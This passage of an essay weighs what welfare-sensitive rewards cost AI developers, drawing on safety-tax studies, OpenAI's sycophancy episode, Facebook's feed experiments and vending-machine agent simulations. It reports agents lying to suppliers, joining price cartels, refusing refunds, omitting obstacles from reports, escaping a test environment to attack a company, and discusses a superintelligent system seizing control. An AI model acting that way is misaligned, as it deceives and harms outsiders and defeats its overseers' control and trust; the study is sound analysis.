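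The $15.3 million is probably also too high because it counts lost revenue as lost profit. A company that keeps 60 cents of each dollar after running costs would lose $5 million from a month's delay. However, lower task success can cost more than the amount in the table, because the company loses the $2 million every year it sells the agent. It could try to recover the loss by running the agent several times on difficult files. But if running the agent normally costs $10 million a year, 30 percent more computing would cost $3 million, so the company would do better to accept the $2 million loss.

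If the grader is cheap and fast and there is no delay, almost all of the disadvantage of a welfare-sensitive reward is lower task success. Whether premise 3 holds would then depend mainly on how much ability a model loses when its training also covers harm.

### InstructGPT

The best-known early measurement comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers started with GPT-3, a pretrained model that continued text but didn't reliably do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for fine-tuning, then ranked the model's own answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

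The extra training used little compute. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model on written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two stages together added about 1.8 percent. *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels. Leike, one of the project's team leads, roughly guesses that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's. He adds that most of this cost doesn't depend on the model's size. The work took about nine months at first, but later took about three because the team could reuse data and code.

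Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed most of this decline without making raters like the answers less.

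These results show that training on human approval was cheap compared with building the model, and that it gave customers something they wanted. They don't show how much a welfare-sensitive reward would cost, because the raters couldn't see where an answer would be used or what happened afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues note that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Cost also limited the quality of the signal, because most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

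### Reasoning lost to safety training

More recent research often measures the tax as lost reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured large losses by this standard. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that had learned to reason from worked examples, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. They used two sets of refusals: DirectRefusal, which included a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, which included long reasoning. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, difficult science questions and 1,000 new harmful questions.

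| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers. The performance tax was large, but the development tax was tiny because either kind of safety training took at most 15 minutes on eight processors.

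The trade-off also varied between models. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 percentage point on the science questions after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because SafeChain's reasoning originally came from a related model. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Huang and colleagues trained on safety alone after reasoning training had finished, whereas the InstructGPT team mixed in other material. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much reasoning ability careless safety training can remove than of the smallest achievable loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the loss, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²*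 proposes a short warm-up on safety reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with several verifiable rewards on examples of moderate difficulty. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that a slight loss remains even after such measures.

A developer could also avoid damaging the model's safeguards, which would leave less to repair. Cho and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across six models trained with verifiable rewards, but rose by about 25 points in two models that learned to reason from worked examples, including s1.1-32B.

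Results for individual models differed from the average for verifiable rewards, though. Three of the six models started from mathematics or general versions without instruction training, and the biggest improvements came from a mathematics model that had given harmful answers to 63 percent of the prompts in the largest collection. The 32-billion-parameter model started with much better safeguards, and its share of harmful answers on that collection rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent. A company that starts with a well-behaved model might still have to pay to fix some harmful behavior after training.

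### Agents trained on tasks and harms together

Answering questions is very different from closing insurance files, so studies of agents are more relevant. MACHIAVELLI (2023), an early example, used text adventure games that record harmful acts as well as progress toward a goal. It found some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically, but also that agents could be steered toward less harm while remaining competent. The victims were fictional, and the games had no equivalent of a missed deadline or a lost customer.

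Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, come closer to the comparison that premise 3 needs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Language models wrote the tasks and a program to check each result. The researchers then planted hazards in some tasks without changing the goal, such as a deceptive pop-up, a phishing page or malicious instructions in a file. They define the score for an attempt as

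r = task completion × safety

Safety is 0 if the agent triggers the hazard at any step and 1 otherwise. The formula multiplies task success by safety, so no amount of task success can make up for a harm, whereas a large enough T can in the sum T + k·M.

Kang and colleagues used this standard only to choose which attempts the agent would imitate. The full training set had 2,199 successful attempts at ordinary tasks, 460 attempts that avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals. They also trained versions of the agent on parts of this set for the same number of steps. One test measured how many ordinary computer tasks each version completed, and the other measured how often it avoided a harmful result.

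| Training examples | Tasks completed | Harmful results avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks alone made the agent more capable but hardly any safer. Adding hazard examples and refusals made it much safer with almost no loss in performance. Most of the gain in safety came from the 81 refusals, which made up 3 percent of the examples. But the loss in performance depended heavily on which safety examples the developers chose. When extra refusals replaced the hazard examples, the agent completed 6.5 percentage points fewer tasks than with the full set.

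If the claims agent's revenue moved in proportion to these scores, extra refusals would cost about $12 million a year compared with training on ordinary tasks alone, while the full mix would gain about $1 million, a difference small enough that it could be chance. On the same assumption, the losses Huang and colleagues measured would cost $49 million for DirectRefusal and $11 million for SafeChain. The illustrative $2 million is well within this range, but the range is too wide to show whether a typical developer would lose any revenue.

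The safety test also has a weakness that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any attempt that doesn't end in harm as safe, even if the agent simply failed at the task. The final stage of training used reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion, without the welfare-like term. That stage raised completed tasks to 54.2 percent and lowered avoided harms to 64.3 percent. This result shows that safe habits can survive some task training, but it doesn't show what adding a harm term to the reward would have cost.

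*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence that safety training can persist through later helpfulness training. The agents were tested on simulated tasks with software tools, and another language model scored them separately on safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness training made the agents slightly more helpful and slightly less safe, but they kept 84 percent of the gains from their earlier safety training.

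Two other studies did penalize harm in the reward. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a closed test environment to distinguish harmless, malicious and sensitive requests and tool results. They report that the agents resisted attacks much better and remained useful on harmless tasks. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes training search agents with rewards for useful and safe answers and a penalty for each unsafe search query, and reports that this can improve safety without making the agents less useful. So a harm term needn't make an agent noticeably worse at its job. But the harms in both studies are mainly malicious requests, compromised tools and unsafe content, which an agent can often avoid without giving up anything its customer wants.

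### Whether the tax can be negative

Some researchers think that alignment can make a system more capable, which would make the tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses learning from human feedback as its main example. It argues that the leading companies all adopted the method probably because it made their models more useful, and not mainly because they feared catastrophe. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Leike likewise thinks the tax on usability was strongly negative for most uses, because a pretrained model hasn't been trained to help anyone. He cautions that the preference figures for InstructGPT don't account for content restrictions, which may make a model refuse legitimate work.

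There is some evidence that training on hazards can improve task completion in agents too. Kang and colleagues' agent completed 53.2 percent of tasks when its training included hazard examples and 49.0 percent when it didn't. This may be because learning to ignore a deceptive pop-up and carry on is also useful for office work.

Several commenters on *The case for a negative alignment tax* object to its baseline. One argues that human feedback mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, and doubts that asking raters to prefer only helpful answers would make a model less capable. Another says that spending money on alignment is still a tax if a company could gain more ability by spending it elsewhere. The post's defenders reply that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities.

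The objection about the baseline matters for the choice of reward. Suppose the claims agent would earn $80 million with no reinforcement learning, $100 million with a task-completion reward, and $98 million with a welfare term added. Compared with no reinforcement learning, adding the welfare term has a negative tax of $18 million. But the developer can also choose the task-completion reward alone, and compared with that the tax is $2 million.

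A task-completion reward already teaches the considerate habits that raise the task score, such as saying in a letter which document is missing. The welfare term makes a difference only in the remaining cases, where it is most likely to lower the task score.

A negative tax is therefore most plausible when the task score leaves out something the customer would pay for. In an earlier example, helpful letters raised an insurer's average profit by $20 a claim because more policyholders renewed, but profit varied too much to be used as a training signal. A welfare score could serve as a proxy for those renewals. On 100,000 claims a year, the extra profit would be $2 million, enough to offset the loss in task success. But the insurer would receive this money, and the company that trained the agent would benefit only if it could charge for the improvement.

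### Refusing, obeying and caring

Most of the evidence above is about whether agents refuse harmful requests or follow instructions. A claims agent could refuse to forge a surveyor's report, obey an order to close every file within a day, and still have no concern for claimants.

InstructGPT shows that a model can become better at following instructions without becoming consistently less harmful. It produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually obey the user "even if that could lead to harm in the real world".

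The costs also arise in different places. A rough estimate of the performance tax is

lost task success = share of files with a conflict × success lost in each

If an employee asks the claims agent for a forgery in one file out of 1,000, refusing means failing that task, but the tax is only 0.1 percent. Most insurers wouldn't want the forgery anyway. Following instructions better usually raises task success, because the person giving the instruction is also the customer. Treating claimants well lowers expected task success by 0.4 in each file like the storm-damage claim. If these files are 5 percent of the total, the tax is 2 percent, but if a hurricane raises their share to 20 percent, the tax rises to 8 percent, or $8 million a year.

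Kang and colleagues' five kinds of hazard also mainly test whether an agent can avoid being tricked, and none of the hazard checks measures how a person outside the task fares. Their near-zero tax is encouraging for safe computer use, but the claims agent could avoid every phishing page and still score best by refusing valid claims.

### Long-running agents

The tests that Kang and colleagues used allowed at most 50 steps, and InstructGPT's raters judged single answers. The effect of considerate treatment on task completion could be larger or smaller for an agent that manages an insurer's claims for months. If considerate treatment added a 0.1 percent chance of failure at each step, it would cause about 5 percent of 50-step tasks to fail, but 63 percent of 1,000-step tasks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But an agent with months to work can handle other files while it waits for a claimant's letter, so patience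 might slow it less than it slows an agent that practises on one file at a time.

Results for today's models may not apply to more capable ones. Leike warns that reusing current methods will eventually stop working, once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. For the future agents that Byrnes describes in *Foom & Doom 2*, there is no candidate reward whose cost could be estimated.

For language-model agents, a fairly simple experiment could directly measure how much a welfare term reduces task success. Researchers would train several copies of one model in the same long-running environments, with the same amount of reinforcement learning. One copy would get only the task-completion reward, and the others would also get a welfare term, each with a different weight. The researchers would then compare each copy's task success with its effects on people, using measurements not used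 in training. None of the studies above makes this comparison. The published figures also come mostly from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, trained on much smaller budgets than the largest commercial agents.

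## Whether customers pay for other people's welfare

If insurers paid more for a claims agent that treats claimants well, the extra income could cover the $15.3 million that the better reward costs. Premise 4 of the economic argument is that customers don't pay this cost. Whether they pay it depends on who benefits from the better treatment and whether customers can see it.

### Buyers, users and everyone else

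An AI agent has a buyer who pays for it, users who work with it, and people who are affected by what it does. One person can be all three, such as someone who pays for a chatbot and asks it what to cook. The claims agent's buyer is the insurer, and its users are the employees who instruct it and read its files. The people affected include the claimant, the claimant's family and perhaps a neighbour whose ceiling is dripping because of the same burst pipe.

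A developer can charge for a benefit only if the buyer values it and notices it. An insurer values clear letters because they reduce phone calls, and it can see the difference within weeks. It gains nothing from the neighbour's relief, which economists call an externality because the neighbour is neither buyer nor seller. Claimants don't buy the agent, but they buy insurance, so the insurer has some reason to keep them happy. However, a household that claims once in ten years chooses its insurer long before it finds out how the agent treats people.

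Harms that appear late are also hard to charge for. Suppose the agent closes a file on a flooded kitchen before the floor has dried, and mould appears 18 months later. The insurer may have replaced the agent by then, and nobody is likely to connect the mould with the old agent.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) describes how reward designers leave out harm to others. If a news recommender learns to maximise clicks, editors may start writing clickbait headlines, an effect its designers missed by treating the supply of articles as fixed. A self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface shifts the burden of safety from its designers to pedestrians. An agent can also harm others because of how far ahead it plans. The center proposes "Reward Reports", which record what a system optimises and whom it may affect,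 and which developers keep updating after release. Such a report could help an insurer notice harm to a neighbour, but it wouldn't give the insurer a financial reason to prevent it.

### Who gains from fairer claims handling

Suppose fairer handling saves the insurers that use the claims agent $10 million in complaints and lawsuits, and is worth $40 million to claimants. These illustrative figures cover one year, after which a new version replaces the agent.

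| | Developer and insurers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the welfare-sensitive reward | −$15.3 million | −$15.3 million |
| Fewer complaints and lawsuits | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| Benefit to claimants | – | +$40 million |
| Total | −$5.3 million | +$34.7 million |

The reward is well worth adopting for society, but the businesses that would have to adopt it would lose money. Even if the insurers passed all their savings to the developer, the developer would still be $5.3 million short.

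This calculation doesn't involve competitors, so a monopolist would face the same figures and would also decline, unless it was willing to lose money for claimants' sake. Competition matters for developers that would accept the loss.

In general, if the reward costs c, saves the buyer b and is worth e to everyone else, the businesses gain when c < b and society gains when c < b + e. Here, a reward costing between $10 million and $50 million would benefit society but lose the businesses money. The earlier estimate of $10.4 million with an AI grader is slightly more than the insurers would save, but their saving would cover the $3.9 million version, which also has a shorter delay. This assumes that the cheaper grader measures fairness as well as people do.

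The result also depends on how long the agent stays in use. In a second year the insurers would save another $10 million, while the developer would lose only another $2 million from lower task success. Over two years the businesses would come out $2.7 million ahead. A buyer that expects to replace its agent within a year has no reason to wait for that gain.

The table leaves out claim payments because they move money from insurers to claimants without changing the total. These payments would make insurers even less willing to pay for claimants' welfare, since an agent that refuses valid claims also saves the insurer the money it owes on them.

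Claimants could in principle pay for the better agent through their premiums. If the insurers cover two million households, the missing $5.3 million comes to $2.65 a household, and the average benefit is $20, so every household should be glad to pay. But a household comparing policies can't tell which insurer has the fairer agent, and an insurer could charge the extra $2.65 while keeping the old agent.

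Insurers have a similar problem when they choose between developers. Lawsuits can take years, so a three-month trial of the agent might reveal only $3 million of the $10 million. An insurer that pays only for what it has seen would offer the developer $3 million.

### The thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT

A convenient measure can also mislead a company about the welfare of its own users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the episode.

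OpenAI already combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers' impressions, and released the model.

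The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the reversal to users' complaints.

OpenAI corrected this harm within days because it was obvious and affected the people using the product. A slightly less flattering model might have passed the same tests and drawn few complaints. Also, only users can rate responses, so if ChatGPT encouraged someone to send their sister an angry message, the sister could not give it a thumbs-down.

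In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, so it is prepared to accept some delay to protect users. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the feedback buttons from that of the other changes.

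### Posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook earns its money from advertisers rather than users, and what users read can also affect people who never open the site. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes an experiment that came close to a welfare-sensitive reward. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. Facebook's engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down in people's feeds.

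The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company counts these visits as "sessions", a number its executives watch closely. An internal summary called the results good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". Facebook approved the second version, which applied to more posts but moved each one down less. It left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds than the first version had, but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

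Facebook had a working predictor and could run it on every post at little expense, so it had the means to give welfare more weight. In the terms used earlier, it instead lowered k, the weight on the welfare measure, until there was no measurable drop in usage, keeping only the part of the benefit it could get without one.

Facebook disputes that usage decided the matter. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company had never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Employees also described a motive besides money, saying policy executives had blocked or narrowed other measures for fear of hitting right-wing publishers hardest. The executive in charge of that work disputed this too. The article doesn't give the size of the drop in sessions, so nobody outside Facebook can say how much revenue the stronger version would have cost.

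The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal Facebook documents that describe effects on people outside the transaction. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts, which the feed weighted heavily. Some European political parties told the company that they had shifted their policies to do better on the platform, and those policies would also affect voters without a Facebook account.

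Later experiments make the harm to society less clear. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, changes to people's feeds sharply reduced their exposure to political news and how often they clicked or reacted, but had no substantive effect on how extreme or hostile their politics were. Users may therefore misjudge what is bad for the world, in which case Facebook gave up less than its employees thought. But the experiments couldn't measure an effect like the one the European parties described, because they changed what some individuals saw while parties and publishers went on writing for everyone else.

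### Agents told to maximise profit

Facebook's managers chose between usage and welfare themselves, but an agent that runs a business makes many such choices on its own. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studies these choices in a simulation described in its *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who demand refunds. It is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

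In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), the striking failures were breakdowns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and tried to close the business. More recent models stay in business, so how they run it has become more interesting. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three new models with earlier ones.

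| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods without paying, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but took no part in cartels |

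Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the figure up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00. That supplier matched the invented price, so the machine's owner saved money and the supplier unknowingly bore the loss.

Some of the profits also came at shoppers' expense. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements. The cartels were unstable. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6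 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Andon Labs told these agents to make a profit but did not use their bank balances as a training reward. The results are therefore weak evidence about premise 2, which concerns what training does to an agent. They show how models with their developers' usual training behave when an owner asks only for profit. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game.

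The wording of the instruction can matter a good deal. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes pricing agents told both to maximise profit and to avoid collusion. Their average profit gain over normal competition was zero. An owner can thus protect shoppers by telling agents not to collude, but gives up any extra profit that collusion would have earned.

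### The case for trusting buyers

GPT-6 Astra, the one model in Andon Labs' comparison that never lied, also earned the most. If dishonesty were the way to make money, it should have earned less than GPT-6 Sol. The evidence from other models is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 didn't deceive anyone, though it still joined some cartels, and that it earned much less than earlier Claude models. But one of its main failings was falling for scam suppliers, which an honest agent can learn to avoid. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that lying to suppliers returned in Fable 5, a successor to Opus 4.8. The models' conduct has changed from one release to the next under much the same instructions, so developers' training choices probably matter more than the profit goal alone.

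Buyers also have a selfish reason to want an honest agent. An owner who reads that an agent gave a supplier a made-up price may wonder whether it also makes up figures in its reports. If honesty is a general habit, an owner who pays for an agent that is honest with them also gets one that is honest with suppliers, at no extra cost. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot suggests that this can happen, because its honesty carried over to other settings.

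Owners may still fail to notice when an agent is dishonest with them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that two newer models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A manager who reads a smooth report has little reason to suspect an omission. Automatic checks could help. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a method in which a language model picks out the factual claims in agents' emails, and a program compares most of them with the simulation's log. A real business could similarly check claims about prices and stock against its own records, but it has no such records of harm to outsiders, such as damage to a neighbour's ceiling.

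Liability can make a business care about outsiders even when its customers don't. A business that joins a cartel can be prosecuted, and a supplier who discovers a fake quote may sue or stop trading with it. For the claims agent, the better reward falls $5.3 million short of being profitable for insurers, which is about 13 percent of the $40 million that claimants lose. If courts and regulators made insurers bear one more dollar in every seven of those losses, insurers would have reason to pay for the better agent. This works only if claimants find out that the agent treated them badly and can prove it.

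Concern for its reputation can lead a company to limit harm to others even without a lawsuit. This year OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks* reports that OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A company that cared only about this quarter's sales would have been less likely to do that.

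Harm to small victims takes longer to become public. The International Business Times article also describes how OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki between May and June. A moderator was already deleting the material in June, but outside researchers found the edits only in late August, and Reuters reported them in September. The harm is even harder to see when a claimant gives up on a valid $800 claim.

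### What business buyers choose

Developers evidently believe that trustworthiness sells. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports OpenAI's claims that Astra is its most aligned model yet and is safer to delegate to. OpenAI's launch material also quoted Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, praising Astra for distinguishing documents from established records and for pointing out unsupported assumptions. A law firm has good reason to pay for that, because an unsupported assumption can lose it a case.

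The seller selected Grupen's testimonial, which concerns the quality of work for the client and doesn't mention the people on the other side of the case. Tom's Hardware also describes cheaper models becoming very popular and putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. Claims in a launch announcement can't show how much more a buyer would pay for an agent that treats outsiders better. A stronger test would offer businesses two agents with equal task scores, one of them independently certified as fairer to third parties, and record how much more they paid for the certified one.

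Andon Labs' figures roughly illustrate the choice such a buyer might face. A simulated year with Astra costs $810 in fees and leaves the owner with $14,705 after fees, while a year with Sol costs $104 and leaves $14,324. The $381 difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the results, so an owner looking only at money could reasonably pick either. A small discount on Sol would lead that owner to choose it, even though Sol lies to suppliers.

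Nobody has shown how these habits would affect sales outside a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start businesses with real customers. The ventures displayed had made between zero and four sales each, and all were losing money. Real suppliers might check a quote that simulated suppliers accept.

### Which kinds of welfare the market covers

The evidence fits a division by who benefits and how soon the buyer can tell.

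| Who benefits | The buyer notices quickly | The buyer notices late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Covered | Covered only where audits or experience reveal the problem |
| User | Mostly covered, since unhappy users complain or leave | Weakly covered, especially when the harm is pleasant at first |
| Everyone else | Covered as far as law, publicity or the buyer's own customers make the buyer pay | Mostly uncovered, unless good conduct toward the buyer happens to extend to outsiders |

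Insurers would pay for the claims agent to make accurate decisions, write clear letters, and be fair enough to avoid predictable lawsuits. They would pay much less for it to keep a family out of debt after a lawful refusal, and almost nothing for it to spare the neighbour.

Premise 4 is therefore too broad. Customers pay for a welfare-sensitive reward when it saves them at least as much as it costs, as in the $3.9 million version. The premise is much stronger for outsiders whose losses are small, scattered or slow to appear. A reward that accounts for those losses would require a law or a developer willing to accept a lower profit.

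## Whether competition forces the cheaper reward

Premise 5 of the economic argument is that if a developer accepts a lower profit for the sake of outsiders, rivals unwilling to do the same will undercut its prices or get to market first. People who worry about competition in AI sometimes mean competition between the AI systems themselves, which they fear the least scrupulous systems will win. An argument against one of these claims may not apply to the other.

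### Rivalry between AI systems

The vending-machine agents described earlier competed on a small scale. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes answers an argument about competition on a much larger scale, that future AIs will be pure consequentialists because such AIs will outcompete all the others. A pure consequentialist judges an action only by the state of the world it leads to, while an impure one also has other preferences, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend.

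Byrnes doesn't think this is a strong argument. He mainly expects a single superintelligent system to take control and keep rivals from appearing, and he thinks a system that isn't purely consequentialist could do that. No human is a pure consequentialist, including the mathematician John von Neumann, yet Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann could stop any other AI from ever coming into existence. Its scruples would then not put it at a disadvantage, because it would have no ruthless competitors.

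His reply depends on one system prevailing. Kokotajlo describes a different future, in which billions of AI agents gradually dominate the economy and no single person, group or system holds most of the power. The most popular and successful designs would shape that future, and an AI willing to cut ethical corners would have an advantage over one that wasn't. Kokotajlo thinks the advantage may be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would make it decisive.

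Competition also takes time to change which agents are most common. If corner-cutting agents multiplied 1 percent faster each year than scrupulous ones, starting from equal numbers, they would need about 70 years to outnumber them two to one. With a 10 percent advantage, they would need a little over seven years.

Byrnes's reply and Kokotajlo's doubt about the size of the advantage leave open how developers will treat one another. A company chooses a reward function before its agent meets any rival agent, and it can lose customers to a cheaper product even if the two agents never interact. If Byrnes is right that one system will prevail, the race between developers could be worse. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, one project's system improves so fast that it gains control, and a project whose system arrives 100 days later loses even if that system is twice as capable and half the price.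 Byrnes also expects a high alignment tax even if somebody finds a workable plan. A developer who believed all this would have a strong motive to skip a better reward that took months to get right.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two firms sell claims agents, and each earns $50 million a year before accounting for the choice of reward. All figures here are illustrative. The welfare-sensitive reward has a net cost of $5.3 million, the amount left in the earlier example after insurers passed on their savings. Each firm that uses the task-completion reward lowers both firms' earnings by $15 million, for instance because badly treated claimants make insurers wary of all automated claims handling. If only one firm uses the task-completion reward, it takes $s million in sales from its rival.

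A firm's earnings then depend on its own choice and its rival's:

| The firm's reward | s = 20, rival uses welfare-sensitive | s = 20, rival uses task-completion | s = 5, rival uses welfare-sensitive | s = 5, rival uses task-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-sensitive | 44.7 | 9.7 | 44.7 | 24.7 |
| Task-completion | 55 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

When s is 20, a firm earns more with the task-completion reward whatever its rival does. It earns 55 instead of 44.7 if the rival uses the welfare-sensitive reward, and 20 instead of 9.7 if the rival uses the task-completion reward. Both firms therefore choose the task-completion reward and earn 20 each, although each would have earned 44.7 if both had chosen the welfare-sensitive one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When s is 5, a firm earns more with the welfare-sensitive reward whatever its rival does, so there is no dilemma.

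If c is the net cost of the welfare-sensitive reward and h is the loss a firm causes itself by using the other one, the task-completion reward pays when

s + c > h

With these figures, the threshold is 15 − 5.3 = 9.7. It is the same whichever reward the rival uses, because switching to the task-completion reward takes s from a rival that hasn't switched and avoids losing s to one that has.

Competition changes the outcome only if the shared loss h lies between c and c + s. If h were 4, a firm would use the task-completion reward even with no sales at stake, for the same reason as the monopolist in the earlier example. If h were 30, neither firm would use it even at s = 20. Premise 5 therefore matters only where callous agents hurt the firms that sell them, but not enough to outweigh the value of the customers those firms would win.

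A cheaper welfare-sensitive reward raises the threshold. The $3.9 million version saved insurers $10 million, so if they pass all of that on, its net cost is −$6.1 million. The threshold then rises to 21.1, and neither firm has an incentive to use the task-completion reward even at s = 20. A penalty on firms that use the task-completion reward also raises the threshold, but it would have to exceed $10.3 million to deter them at s = 20.

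Adding competitors lowers the threshold if they share the same total loss. With two firms, one firm's choice of the task-completion reward causes a total loss of 30. If five firms share that loss equally, each loses 6 and the threshold is 0.7. With six firms, the threshold is slightly below zero, so each would choose the task-completion reward even if doing so won it no customers.

The size of s depends on how easily buyers can compare agents and switch between them. Insurers tied to three-year contracts can't leave quickly, while those who choose the top scorer on a public ranking might all leave at once. Delay also affects s, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company which postpones a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The net cost of 5.3 already includes the developer's own revenue lost to delay and lower task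 success, so s should count only further sales that move to the rival. s could be negative if buyers moved toward the firm they trusted more.

### Playing more than once

The two firms would compete again every year, so they could escape the dilemma by each threatening to use the task-completion reward permanently if the other ever does. At s = 20, a firm that switches to that reward first gains 10.3 in the first year and loses 24.7 in every later year. The threat deters it if a dollar next year is worth at least 29 cents to it now.

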